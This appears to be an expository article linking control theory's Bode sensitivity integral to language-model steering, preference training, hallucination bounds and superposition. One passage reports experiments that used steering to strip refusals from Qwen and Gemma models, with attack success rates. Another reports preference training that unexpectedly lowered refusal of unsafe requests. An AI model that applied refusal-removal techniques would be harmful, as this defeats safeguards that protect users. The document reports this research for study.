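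The amount of harm also depends on which disturbances occur. Bode's integral weights every frequency equally, whether or not any disturbance occurs there, just as Schaffer's theorem weights every case equally. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, gives two examples from NASA satellites. SORCE, which studied the Sun's radiation, used star trackers to measure where it was pointing, and their measurement noise fell in the band that feedback amplified. When engineers halved the control system's bandwidth, it suppressed slow disturbances less, but the satellite pointed more accurately. For NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope with strong disturbances near one cycle every ten seconds, engineers chose a weaker controller for the same reason.

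In practice, a designer can spread the amplification only so thinly. As Stein explains, a slight amplification over a wide band requires L to follow a precise pattern throughout that band, but real hardware behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Beyond it, a designer can only ensure that L becomes small, which leaves |S| close to 1. Seron and colleagues prove that if L must shrink fast enough above a given frequency, only a limited part of the amplification can occur there. The rest must occur below that frequency, where strong suppression then forces a high peak in |S|.

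### The X-29 aircraft

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental forward-swept-wing aircraft that flew from 1984 to 1992. It was unstable in pitch because, when the nose rose, the extra lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity and pushed the nose up further. At some speeds, the unstable pole was as large as 6 radians per second, so without control, a small deviation would double about every 0.12 seconds.

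Stein assumed an idealised sensitivity curve. It rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a peak value M at frequency Ω₁, the limit of good performance. It then stays at M up to the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. Putting this curve into Bode's integral gives

Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M = πp

which simplifies to

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is exp(21.85/40), or about 1.73. For a stable aircraft, with p = 0, the peak would be 1.08. Doubling the available bandwidth Ωₐ to 80 would reduce the unstable aircraft's peak to 1.31.

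The peak matters because it shows how close the system comes to instability. Military standards required a phase margin of 45 degrees, so the correction could lag by an extra eighth of a cycle before the aircraft became unstable. A peak of 1.31 would have guaranteed almost exactly that margin, but a peak of 1.73 guarantees only about 34 degrees. Stein obtained at best 35 degrees with a realistic version of the curve.

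Several teams used advanced design software to look for a controller that met the standard, and argued over why none could find one. The X-29 eventually flew under a special exemption. Stein thought a short calculation with Bode's integral would have revealed the difficulty at the start.

### NASA's correction

The calculation depends heavily on Ωₐ. Stein considered several parts of the aircraft and chose 40 radians per second because fighter-sized aircraft typically start to bend at about that frequency, and because the flight computer, which took 80 samples a second, could not handle much faster signals accurately.

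Grauer's 2025 NASA study, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, used detailed models of the X-29 and its control system and found that the number was reasonable but both reasons for it were wrong. The structure did not begin to bend until about 70 radians per second. The computer split its time between two control tasks, so it ran each only 40 times a second, but that was fast enough. The main limit came from the actuators, which move the control surfaces and have a pole at 20.2 radians per second.

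In one of Grauer's models, the aircraft with its actuators and a basic controller had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Adding the sensor and filters reduced this to about 16, and adding lead compensation, the part of the controller that offsets lag, raised it to about 40. Bode's integral was 9.587 in all three versions, which is π times the model's unstable pole of 3.05. The available bandwidth, and with it the height of the peak, therefore depended partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated available bandwidth as a property of the hardware alone.

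This makes the formula hard to use before a controller exists. An engineer who used the actuator pole as Ωₐ would have predicted a peak of almost 3 for the X-29, which Grauer considers too pessimistic. Stein's value of 40 was too optimistic. For the two most unstable models, with poles just above 5, it gives a peak of about 1.6, but the actual peaks were 2.0 and 2.7.

Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer NASA aircraft. An estimate of Ωₐ based on its hardware again gave peaks that were too low. Even so, the stability margins Grauer calculated directly from the models were adequate. Grauer concludes that Stein's method helps explain why unstable aircraft are hard to control, but is too imprecise to set limits for a particular design.

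## Whether Bode's theorem applies to language models

Bode's theorem does not show that suppressing one behaviour in a language model must worsen another. It describes how strongly a single output, such as the temperature of a room, responds to disturbances at different frequencies. The claim about language models concerns different behaviours on different prompts, and nobody seems to have defined a conserved integral for those. The theorem may still apply to some kinds of steering, but it would limit something other than the trade-off between behaviours.

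### The parts of the analogy

The theorem needs a loop, a disturbance, a range of frequencies and a conserved quantity. In the heating system, the thermometer and heater form the loop, and the weather is the disturbance. In a language model, the disturbance could be a prompt written to provoke an insult or an unlucky random choice of token, since either can push the model away from the wanted behaviour.

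Frequency is harder to match to something in a language model. It describes how quickly something varies along a sequence, usually time. A model has two natural sequences, its layers and the tokens of its answer, and a toxicity score could change slowly or quickly along either. Prompts have no natural order. A developer could sort them by length, but the model answers each in a separate run, so a correction on one prompt does not carry over to the next.

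Under Bode's theorem, a controller cannot suppress one frequency band and leave every other frequency alone, because all the frequencies belong to one signal in one loop and the correction at any moment can use only past measurements. Prompts to a language model, by contrast, affect each other only through the weights and directions they share, and some share very little. For example, a filter that blocks one exact sentence does not change any other answer.

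The conserved quantity is missing as well. Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of one output's sensitivity. A version for behaviours would need a quantity that stays constant under every intervention, such as some function of the insult rate and the over-refusal rate.

### Fixed steering vectors

The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector in every run. Nothing measures the result, so there is no feedback. The loop gain L is 0, the sensitivity 1/(1 + L) is 1 at every frequency, and Bode's integral is therefore zero. In a linear system, a constant push changes the average output but not the response to disturbances, like an extra heater left running at constant power. So if a fixed vector makes a model less accurate, the waterbed effect is not the reason.

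Projection depends on the current activation, because it removes the activation's component along the chosen direction, however large that component is. At a single layer this is not feedback, since the operation never measures its own result. Projection at every layer is closer to feedback, because each projection after the first removes whatever the model has added back along that direction since the previous one.

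### Text generation

When a model writes, each token it picks becomes part of its input for the next one. This is real feedback, and the same weights operate at every step. It also meets the theorem's condition on delay, which is milder for systems that move in steps and requires only that a correction take at least one step to have an effect.

Language models do not meet the theorem's other conditions. They are nonlinear, and each output is a token from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem describes behaviour over unlimited time, but most answers end after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Ordinary generation also has no target to compare the text with, so a rambling sentence may make further rambling more likely instead of triggering a correction.

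Training from human preferences is a feedback loop too. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. But this loop stops when training ends, so it does not correct the model while people are using it.

### Feedback control across layers

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to a classical controller, treating a model's layers as time steps. The error at each layer is the difference between the mean activations on wanted and unwanted examples, which is also the usual steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector therefore corrects the model in proportion to the error. On this view, activation addition, projection and Mean-AcT (which recalculates the vector at each layer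 after steering the earlier ones) are all proportional controllers.

Proportional control leaves a steady-state error, as a simplified version of the paper's equation shows:

e(k + 1) = A × (e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here e(k) is the error at layer k, u(k) is the steering, A is the share of the error that a layer passes on, and w is the new error that the layer adds. In the paper, w arises because prompts differ. Suppose A is 0.8 and w is 3. Without steering, the error settles at 15, because 0.8 × 15 + 3 = 15. If the steering is half the error, the error settles at 5, because 0.8 × (5 − 2.5) + 3 = 5. It cannot settle at 0, because the steering would then also be 0 and each layer would still add 3.

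The full controller has two further terms:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i × (sum of earlier errors) + K_d × (e(k) − e(k − 1))

The integral term, with strength K_i, grows for as long as the error stays positive, so it can keep correcting after the current error has reached zero. It can also overshoot. The derivative term, with strength K_d, reacts to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. In the example, starting from an error of 15, the first four layers give these errors:

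| Controller | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_p = 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.6 | −6.4 | −9.4 | 0 |
| K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.5, K_d = 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.6 | −4.8 | −8.1 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a randomly initialised 150-layer model and in a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B. They prove a weaker result than the table shows, because in a real model the integral term cancels only the part of w that steering can reach.

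Bode's theorem applies to the simplified loop, which is linear and treats every layer alike. Proportional steering cuts the effect of a constant w from 15 to 5. If w instead alternated between 3 and −3 from layer to layer, steering would increase its effect by 29%, from 1.67 to 2.14. The logarithm of the ratio of steered to unsteered effect averages exactly zero across all frequencies. But both changes are to the same score, so the waterbed effect does not worsen another behaviour in this loop. In a real model, each layer has its own weights, so A changes from layer to layer, which violates the theorem's condition of time-invariance.

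Calling this feedback is also problematic because the controller computes its errors from averages over training prompts, not from the prompt the model is answering. Once computed, the vectors stay the same whatever a user asks.

The method still worked slightly better than simpler ones. On Llama3-8B, it cut the share of toxic completions from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the best proportional method. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 65.3% to 64.5% with the full controller and to 64.2% with the proportional method. In tests of steering to remove refusal from Qwen2.5-14B, the full controller had a higher attack success rate than ordinary difference-of-means steering (92.7% against 90.4%) and a smaller loss on a short maths test. On Gemma2-9B, it again removed more refusals, but the maths loss was slightly larger. These results would not be mixed if each gain in removing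 refusals always came with the same loss in maths. None of these experiments measured sensitivity by frequency, so they do not test Bode's theorem.

### Controllers that measure the current run

Later methods do use feedback. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) measures how well each token's activation matches a wanted direction and steers more often when recent tokens have matched poorly. Its integral term gradually discounts old errors, so it reduces the steady-state error but doesn't remove it. The stability proof relies on a linear approximation. If that approximation held well enough, a limit like Bode's could apply, and suppressing a slow drift in tone might amplify fluctuations from one token to the next.

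*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) steers diffusion language models, which revise a whole answer over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Here too, proportional control leaves an error and an integral term removes it. But the integral term can only correct the error until the model commits to its answer token, and Bode's theorem includes no such deadline.

Robots are a better match, because a robot's movements change what its camera records next. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a language model adapted to turn images and instructions into movements. They tried to make a robot arm move higher or faster. At each step, a controller measured the arm's height or speed and adjusted the steering. They tested a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller like the one above and one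 trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average success on four sets of simulated tasks.

| Method | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Strong fixed steering | 27.4% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71% | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

The controllers barely changed how the arm moved, so these figures make them look more effective than they were. The arm's average speed was 14.2 centimetres per second without steering, 14.3 with the PID controller and 14.2 with the trained one, although the PID controller's target was 30. A second benchmark gives better evidence. The trained controller raised the average speed there from 16.9 to 21.4 and success from 40% to 48.9%. Strong fixed steering reached a speed of 25.2, but success fell to 14.9%. Feedback therefore achieved about half of the increase in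 speed without reducing success.

### Versions of the theorem without linearity

Nonlinearity alone does not rule out a limit like Bode's. In *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, Iglesias and Zang (2002) restated the theorem in terms of a signal's entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about each new value given all the earlier ones. In a linear loop, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies equals the entropy rate of the error minus that of the disturbance. This difference can be defined even for systems that have no sensitivity function. Iglesias and Zang proved that the difference is zero for nonlinear loops that are stable with and without feedback and in which the influence of past inputs fades.

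They attribute Bode's result to causality, meaning that a correction can depend only on the past. Suppose each new disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever came before. A controller can add any number in advance, but this only shifts the range of the error, which remains 2 units wide.

Fang (2014), in *Three laws of feedback systems*, proved a more general version for causal systems with an independent, additive disturbance. In these systems, the entropy rate of the output never falls below that of the disturbance. Unlike a conservation law, this lower bound allows the entropy rate to rise without a matching fall anywhere. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, used the same idea to derive lower bounds on the size of the error. In the example, the largest possible error is at least 1 under any causal controller,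 including one that uses machine learning.

Other results depend on how much information the controller receives. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) studies controllers that receive measurements over a channel of limited capacity. The controller can be nonlinear, but the system it controls must be linear and time-invariant. If that system is stable and the channel carries one bit per step, the controller can at best cut disturbances to a quarter of their size over half of the frequencies. The causal limit still applies, so the controller must amplify disturbances over the other half, by a factor of at least four if it spreads the amplification evenly. If the system is unstable, stabilising it uses some of the channel's capacity, which leaves less for reducing disturbances.

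Yüksel (2018) extended this to nonlinear systems in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*. Information must reach the controller at least as fast as the system expands uncertainty. If every small difference in a one-dimensional system doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one bit per step. The theorem covers long-run averages, and it assumes that the system's next state, before the control is added, always determines its previous one.

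Random sampling in a language model partly fits these results. A program can sample a token by adding independent random noise to every token's score (the logarithm of its probability) and picking the highest total. Steering the model beforehand cannot make this noise predictable. But if a developer subtracts 10 from the score of an insulting word, the odds of that word fall by a factor of about 22,000, while the entropy of the noisy scores stays the same, because shifting a quantity does not change its uncertainty. The entropy limits therefore allow the developer to suppress the insult without making any other behaviour worse.

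### What a theorem for language models would need

A theorem like Bode's for language models would have to fix the prompts and the weight of each harm in advance, and specify which interventions it covers. If it covered every kind of retraining, it would have to show that retraining could not produce a better model. It would also need a quantity that none of the interventions it covers can change, and a proof that holding this quantity constant makes one harm rise when another falls.

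Even in a very simple model, the total of unwanted behaviour need not stay constant. Suppose two unwanted behaviours have scores that are dot products of the activation with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the vector (−1, −1) to the activation lowers both scores by 1. The total would stay constant under every steering vector only if the behaviours' directions added up to zero, and there is no general reason why they should. Next-token probabilities always sum to 1, but this does not fix the total amount of harm.

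No version of Bode's theorem for language models seems to have appeared by late 2026. Nosrati and colleagues describe research that applies other ideas from control theory to these models, such as stability and controllability (whether inputs can bring a system to a wanted state). Neither these properties nor the bounds on steering that Wolf and colleagues derived imply a fixed total like the one in Bode's theorem.

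### How the analogy can help

Control engineers ask what is fixed, what they can spread out and what extra information would change, and these questions are also useful for language models. A fixed steering vector applies the same push to every prompt, so a developer who wants the benefit on harmful prompts must also accept any damage on harmless ones. This constraint comes from the method, and a developer can avoid it by steering only on some prompts.

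Splitting the steering across several weaker interventions may also help. Wolf and colleagues predict that when steering is weak, halving its strength halves the benefit but cuts the loss to a quarter. Two half-strength interventions with independent effects would therefore give the full benefit with half the loss. Only experiments can show whether real steering directions combine this way.

The most important difference between a language model and an ordinary feedback loop may be that the model has the whole prompt before it writes a word. A controller that has information about a disturbance in advance can cancel it, but an ordinary feedback loop can only react, as the heater does once the room starts to cool. A developer can use the prompt to decide whether to steer the model, and how strongly.

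## Where the probability of a suppressed answer goes

The probabilities a language model assigns to all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so when one answer becomes less likely, the others together become more likely by the same amount. Total harm can rise or fall, depending on whether the answers that become more likely are worse or better than the suppressed one.

### Probability is conserved and harm is not

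A model gives each option a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Real models score one token at a time, but this example uses whole answers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a harmful one with a probability of 0.50, a refusal with 0.30, and a variant of the harmful answer with 0.20. A developer lowers the harmful answer's score by 2.94 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Its probability falls to 0.05, and the other two answers share the remaining 0.95 in the same 3:2 ratio as before. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer also raises the refusal's score by 2.

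| Answer | Before | Harmful answer's score lowered | Refusal's score raised as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Harmful variant | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Either harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Lowering the original answer's score reduces the chance of a harmful answer of either kind from 0.70 to 0.43. The original answer loses 0.45 in probability, of which 0.27 goes to the refusal and 0.18 to the variant. That nearly doubles the variant's probability, so somebody who measured only the variant would think the fix had backfired.

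*F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the general rule for small changes in the scores:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × (Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ)

An answer gains probability if its score rises relative to the average score, where each answer is weighted by its probability. The variant's score never changed, so it gained probability only because the average fell. Raising the refusal's score raises the average again, which is why the variant's probability shrinks in the last column. A developer can therefore train the model towards a preferred answer as well as away from the unwanted one. Supervised refusal training does this, at some risk of over-refusal.

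### The squeezing effect

In practice, training rarely lowers one score and leaves the rest alone. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what a training step against one answer does to all the others. They started with a simple classifier that has a softmax output, like a language model's, and trained only its last layer. If a step of size s pushes down answer y, the scores change as follows:

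- The score of y falls by s × (1 − p_y).
- The score of every other answer i rises by s × pᵢ.

The most likely of the other answers therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows one step with s = 2 for a model with four possible answers.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94.1% | 67.7% |
| B | 15% | 4.8% | 25.6% |
| C | 4% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
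| D | 1% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains 14 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody marked as bad. The scores of B and C also rose, but A's rose so much more that B and C lost probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A, the answer the model usually gives, makes all the others more likely.

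In a simple softmax classifier, the suppressed answer provably always loses probability, and the most likely of the other answers always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting probabilities. If all answers start equally likely, the others share the gain equally. If one answer is much more likely than the others, all the others tend to lose probability, most of all when the suppressed answer was already very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in the same kind of classifier, which confirms that it comes from the softmax function and not from anything specific to language.

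Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, applies this push repeatedly. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also pulls the preferred answer up. If both answers were single tokens following the same prompt, the pull and the push would cancel for every other token in the simple classifier. But once two longer answers diverge, each later token follows different text, so no matching pull offsets the push against the rejected answer.

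To see whether squeezing occurs in real language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with between 0.4 and 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probability the models assigned to various answers to 500 of the prompts. The rejected answers became less likely, but eventually so did the preferred answers and rephrasings of both. The lost probability went to whichever token was already most likely at each position. In one run, the log-probability of these tokens, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63. These tokens do not necessarily make a good answer, and a model that assigns them too much probability may start repeating phrases.

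Preference pairs often come from people or other models, so the rejected answer may be one the model would almost never give. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before preference optimisation, which then acts on answers the model is likely to give. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, two AI judges compared the result with that of the standard procedure. Both preferred the new method's answers only 47% of the time before preference optimisation, but after four passes through the preference data, one preferred them 69% of the time and the other 60%.

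### Training towards refusal that reduced refusal

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the fall in the preferred answer's probability, which they call likelihood displacement. Preference optimisation rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both fall. If the preferred answer drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02, the preferred answer goes from 1.5 times to 10 times as likely as the rejected one. The loss improves, but other answers gain 0.28 in probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

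Both benign and harmful shifts appeared in experiments that trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. This was benign because the probability went to other spellings, such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that gained probability included "Yes", the opposite answer.

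The reason lies in how a model scores words. Each word has an output vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's final activation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activation along the difference between their vectors. As a toy example, suppose the first number in each vector says how negative a word is and the second how emphatic. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1), which points away from negation, because "Never" is the more negative of the two. Moving the activation by half this difference has the following effect:

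| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 60% | 21% |
| Never | −2 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 30% | 78% |

Training made "No" 16 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, as the loss was designed to do, but the model now usually says "Yes".

Training on two similar refusals can have the same effect as training on "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two answers per request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Preference optimisation on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell similarly on requests held back for testing.

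Nobody had asked these models to stay helpful, so no competing goal explains the result. The training made the target behaviour itself worse rather than pushing the problem elsewhere, and total harm on these requests rose. Conservation of probability allows total harm to rise or fall.

Razin and colleagues also found a way to predict which pairs do the damage. Their score, which they call CHES, is

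CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ is the sum of the model's final-layer activations over the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the answers look alike to the model. In tests on general preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores always showed larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. Counting the differences in the text did not predict the falls, so two answers can look quite different to a reader and still cause the problem.

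In refusal training, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for answer length, prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again, so the filter has to discard most of the data. Training on a separate set of answers, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, avoided displacement without any filter.

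### Later evidence and remedies

Similar problems occur in reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimisation, a model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average and penalises those below it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained very little probability, or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derived two causes of the same problem in models that use tools. Penalising wrong answers does more damage if the model already gives them a low probability, as in the squeezing effect, and if their activations resemble those of correct answers, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

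How much displacement matters depends on the task. In open conversation, many answers are acceptable, so displacement may often be harmless. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found models got worse at maths and reasoning after direct preference optimisation. A maths problem has few correct answers, so probability that moves away from a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

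Most remedies keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a supervised loss for this and reports little of the usual decline, though it did not test training without that loss. *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, directs most of the pressure at the rejected answer. The preferred answer's probability stayed fairly steady, whereas under the standard method it rose briefly and then declined.

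*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines a possible cause of displacement, the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The penalty depends on a function f(t), where t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The paper proves that a method can resist displacement only if f has its minimum at t = 1 or above. The standard method uses t × ln t, which has its minimum at about 0.37, so it does not meet this condition. A new method that does meet it reduced displacement and matched the standard one on ordinary benchmarks, mostly in tests with one model and one dataset. The proof shows only that the condition is necessary, so meeting it may not be enough in general.

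Researchers disagree about whether to throw away the pairs that cause displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but changes how the model trains on them. On Llama-3-8B, this worked better than two remedies that only modify the loss.

Dropping negative examples would end the squeezing, but it might also make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of direct preference optimisation and found that late in training, the push against rejected answers shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. This may be part of why preference optimisation generalises better than supervised training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to an uncontrolled push against answers that the model already finds unlikely, rather than to preference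 optimisation itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) suggests using a score to identify individual harmful tokens before each training step.

### Avoiding falsehoods while keeping breadth

A developer who wants to suppress false statements also has to consider where the probability of those statements will go. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that, under certain assumptions, a model that learns only from true statements cannot both avoid every falsehood and keep its full range of true statements.

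The theorem represents the truth as an infinite set of statements. The model has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct, and it trains on random statements from the correct set. After enough training, it should produce only true statements (consistency) and be able to produce every true statement it has not yet seen (breadth). It cannot do both if the list is "non-identifiable", meaning that no procedure can reliably identify the correct set from true examples alone. Most interesting lists are non-identifiable. The original proof covers any program that writes one token at a time, which includes all ordinary language models.

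A simple case shows why this is difficult. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. A bold model will make any statement. If statement 7 is false, nothing in the training data will ever reveal the error. A cautious model withholds the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet seen. If 7 is false, this model eventually withholds only 7 and makes no errors, but if every statement is true, it always withholds a true one.

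The cautious model loses only one statement at a time, so the theorem can hold even when the practical loss is tiny. A model also fails if it gives any falsehood a probability above zero, and the theorem does not establish how often a model must be wrong. The paper also proves a version that lets a model omit any finite number of true statements. Success is still impossible if the model's range of statements eventually stops changing. The cautious model avoids this result only because, if everything is true, the statement it withholds keeps changing.

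The conflict disappears if the training data also include false statements labelled as false. Consistency and breadth are then both achievable for every list the theorem considers. In the example, it would be enough to train the bold model on statement 7 marked as false. The tradeoff between consistency and breadth therefore depends on the information available in training. Negative examples resolve the conflict here, although they cause the problem in the squeezing effect.

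### How abstention changes the result

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, estimate how often a model must be wrong. Their result applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, r is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. If 20% of a billion examples give a birthday that appears only once, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates, a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 19% of the time. r matters because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many do not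 appear at all, and a calibrated model has to guess those.

An earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala, used an odd definition of a false statement. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that framework is anything the source of the training documents could contain. So a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

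The bound allows a model to avoid errors if δ, its miscalibration, is large. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. It is badly calibrated in the bound's sense, because its answers do not follow the probabilities in the training text, but users may not mind. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can move probability from a wrong answer to an abstention.

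OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |

Each column adds up to 100%, but the newer model's error rate is 49 points lower while its rate of correct answers is only 2 points lower. The models differ in other ways too, so greater willingness to abstain may not explain the whole change. Somebody who needs an answer may still see an abstention as a drawback.

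Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so abstaining is better, while one with a 95% chance scores 0.5. They contrast guessing with the habit of opening answers with "Certainly", which a developer can suppress with a single test because the opener hardly affects scores on other tests.

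## How shared internal representations spread an intervention

The usual explanation for side effects on other prompts is interference, in which changing one behaviour affects another because the two share activations or weights. Probability moving between answers to a single prompt cannot explain these effects. Some interference is inevitable if the model has too little capacity to represent its behaviours separately, but better methods may avoid it if the behaviours overlap only because of how the model happened to learn them.

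### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a weapon. Suppose each feature has its own direction among the activations. If an activation holds 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but a model may need many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store the extra features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines these features as sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most texts. Few features are therefore present at once, so their overlaps rarely add up to a large error.

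The overlap between two features is the dot product of their unit vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When steering changes one feature's score, the other's score changes by that amount times the overlap. For example, if the first score rises by 10 and the overlap is 0.2, the second rises by 2.

With more features than dimensions, the overlaps cannot all be zero. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n at least d,

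mean squared overlap between pairs ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

To prove this, we add up the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ for all n vectors. The result is a d × d matrix, whose eigenvalues show how the vectors' total squared length divides among d perpendicular axes. Each vector has length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. The sum of their squares equals the sum of (vᵢ·vⱼ)² over all i and j, and it is smallest when every eigenvalue is n/d. Therefore

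Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)² ≥ d × (n/d)² = n²/d

In n of these terms, a vector is paired with itself, so the overlap is 1. Subtracting those terms from the sum and dividing by the number of terms that remain, n(n − 1), gives the bound.

The simplest case is three vectors in a plane (n = 3, d = 2), where the bound is 1/4. Vectors spaced 120 degrees apart reach it, because each pair has an overlap of −1/2 and so a squared overlap of 1/4. Suppose we instead make two of the vectors perpendicular, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that those two features no longer interfere. If the third vector is (cos θ, sin θ), its squared overlaps with the other two are cos²θ and sin²θ, which add up to 1 for any angle θ. Making one pair perpendicular therefore raises the sum of squared overlaps over the other two pairs from 1/2 to 1.

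The total squared overlap over all three pairs rises from 3/4 to 1, so it is not conserved, even though the change resembles the waterbed effect. The bound also doesn't depend on whether an overlap is positive or negative. In the evenly spaced arrangement, pushing one feature down by 1 pushes each of the others up by 1/2. If we reverse that feature's vector, every squared overlap stays the same, but pushing the feature down now pushes the other two down as well, which would help if all three were unwanted.

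### The size of the minimum overlap

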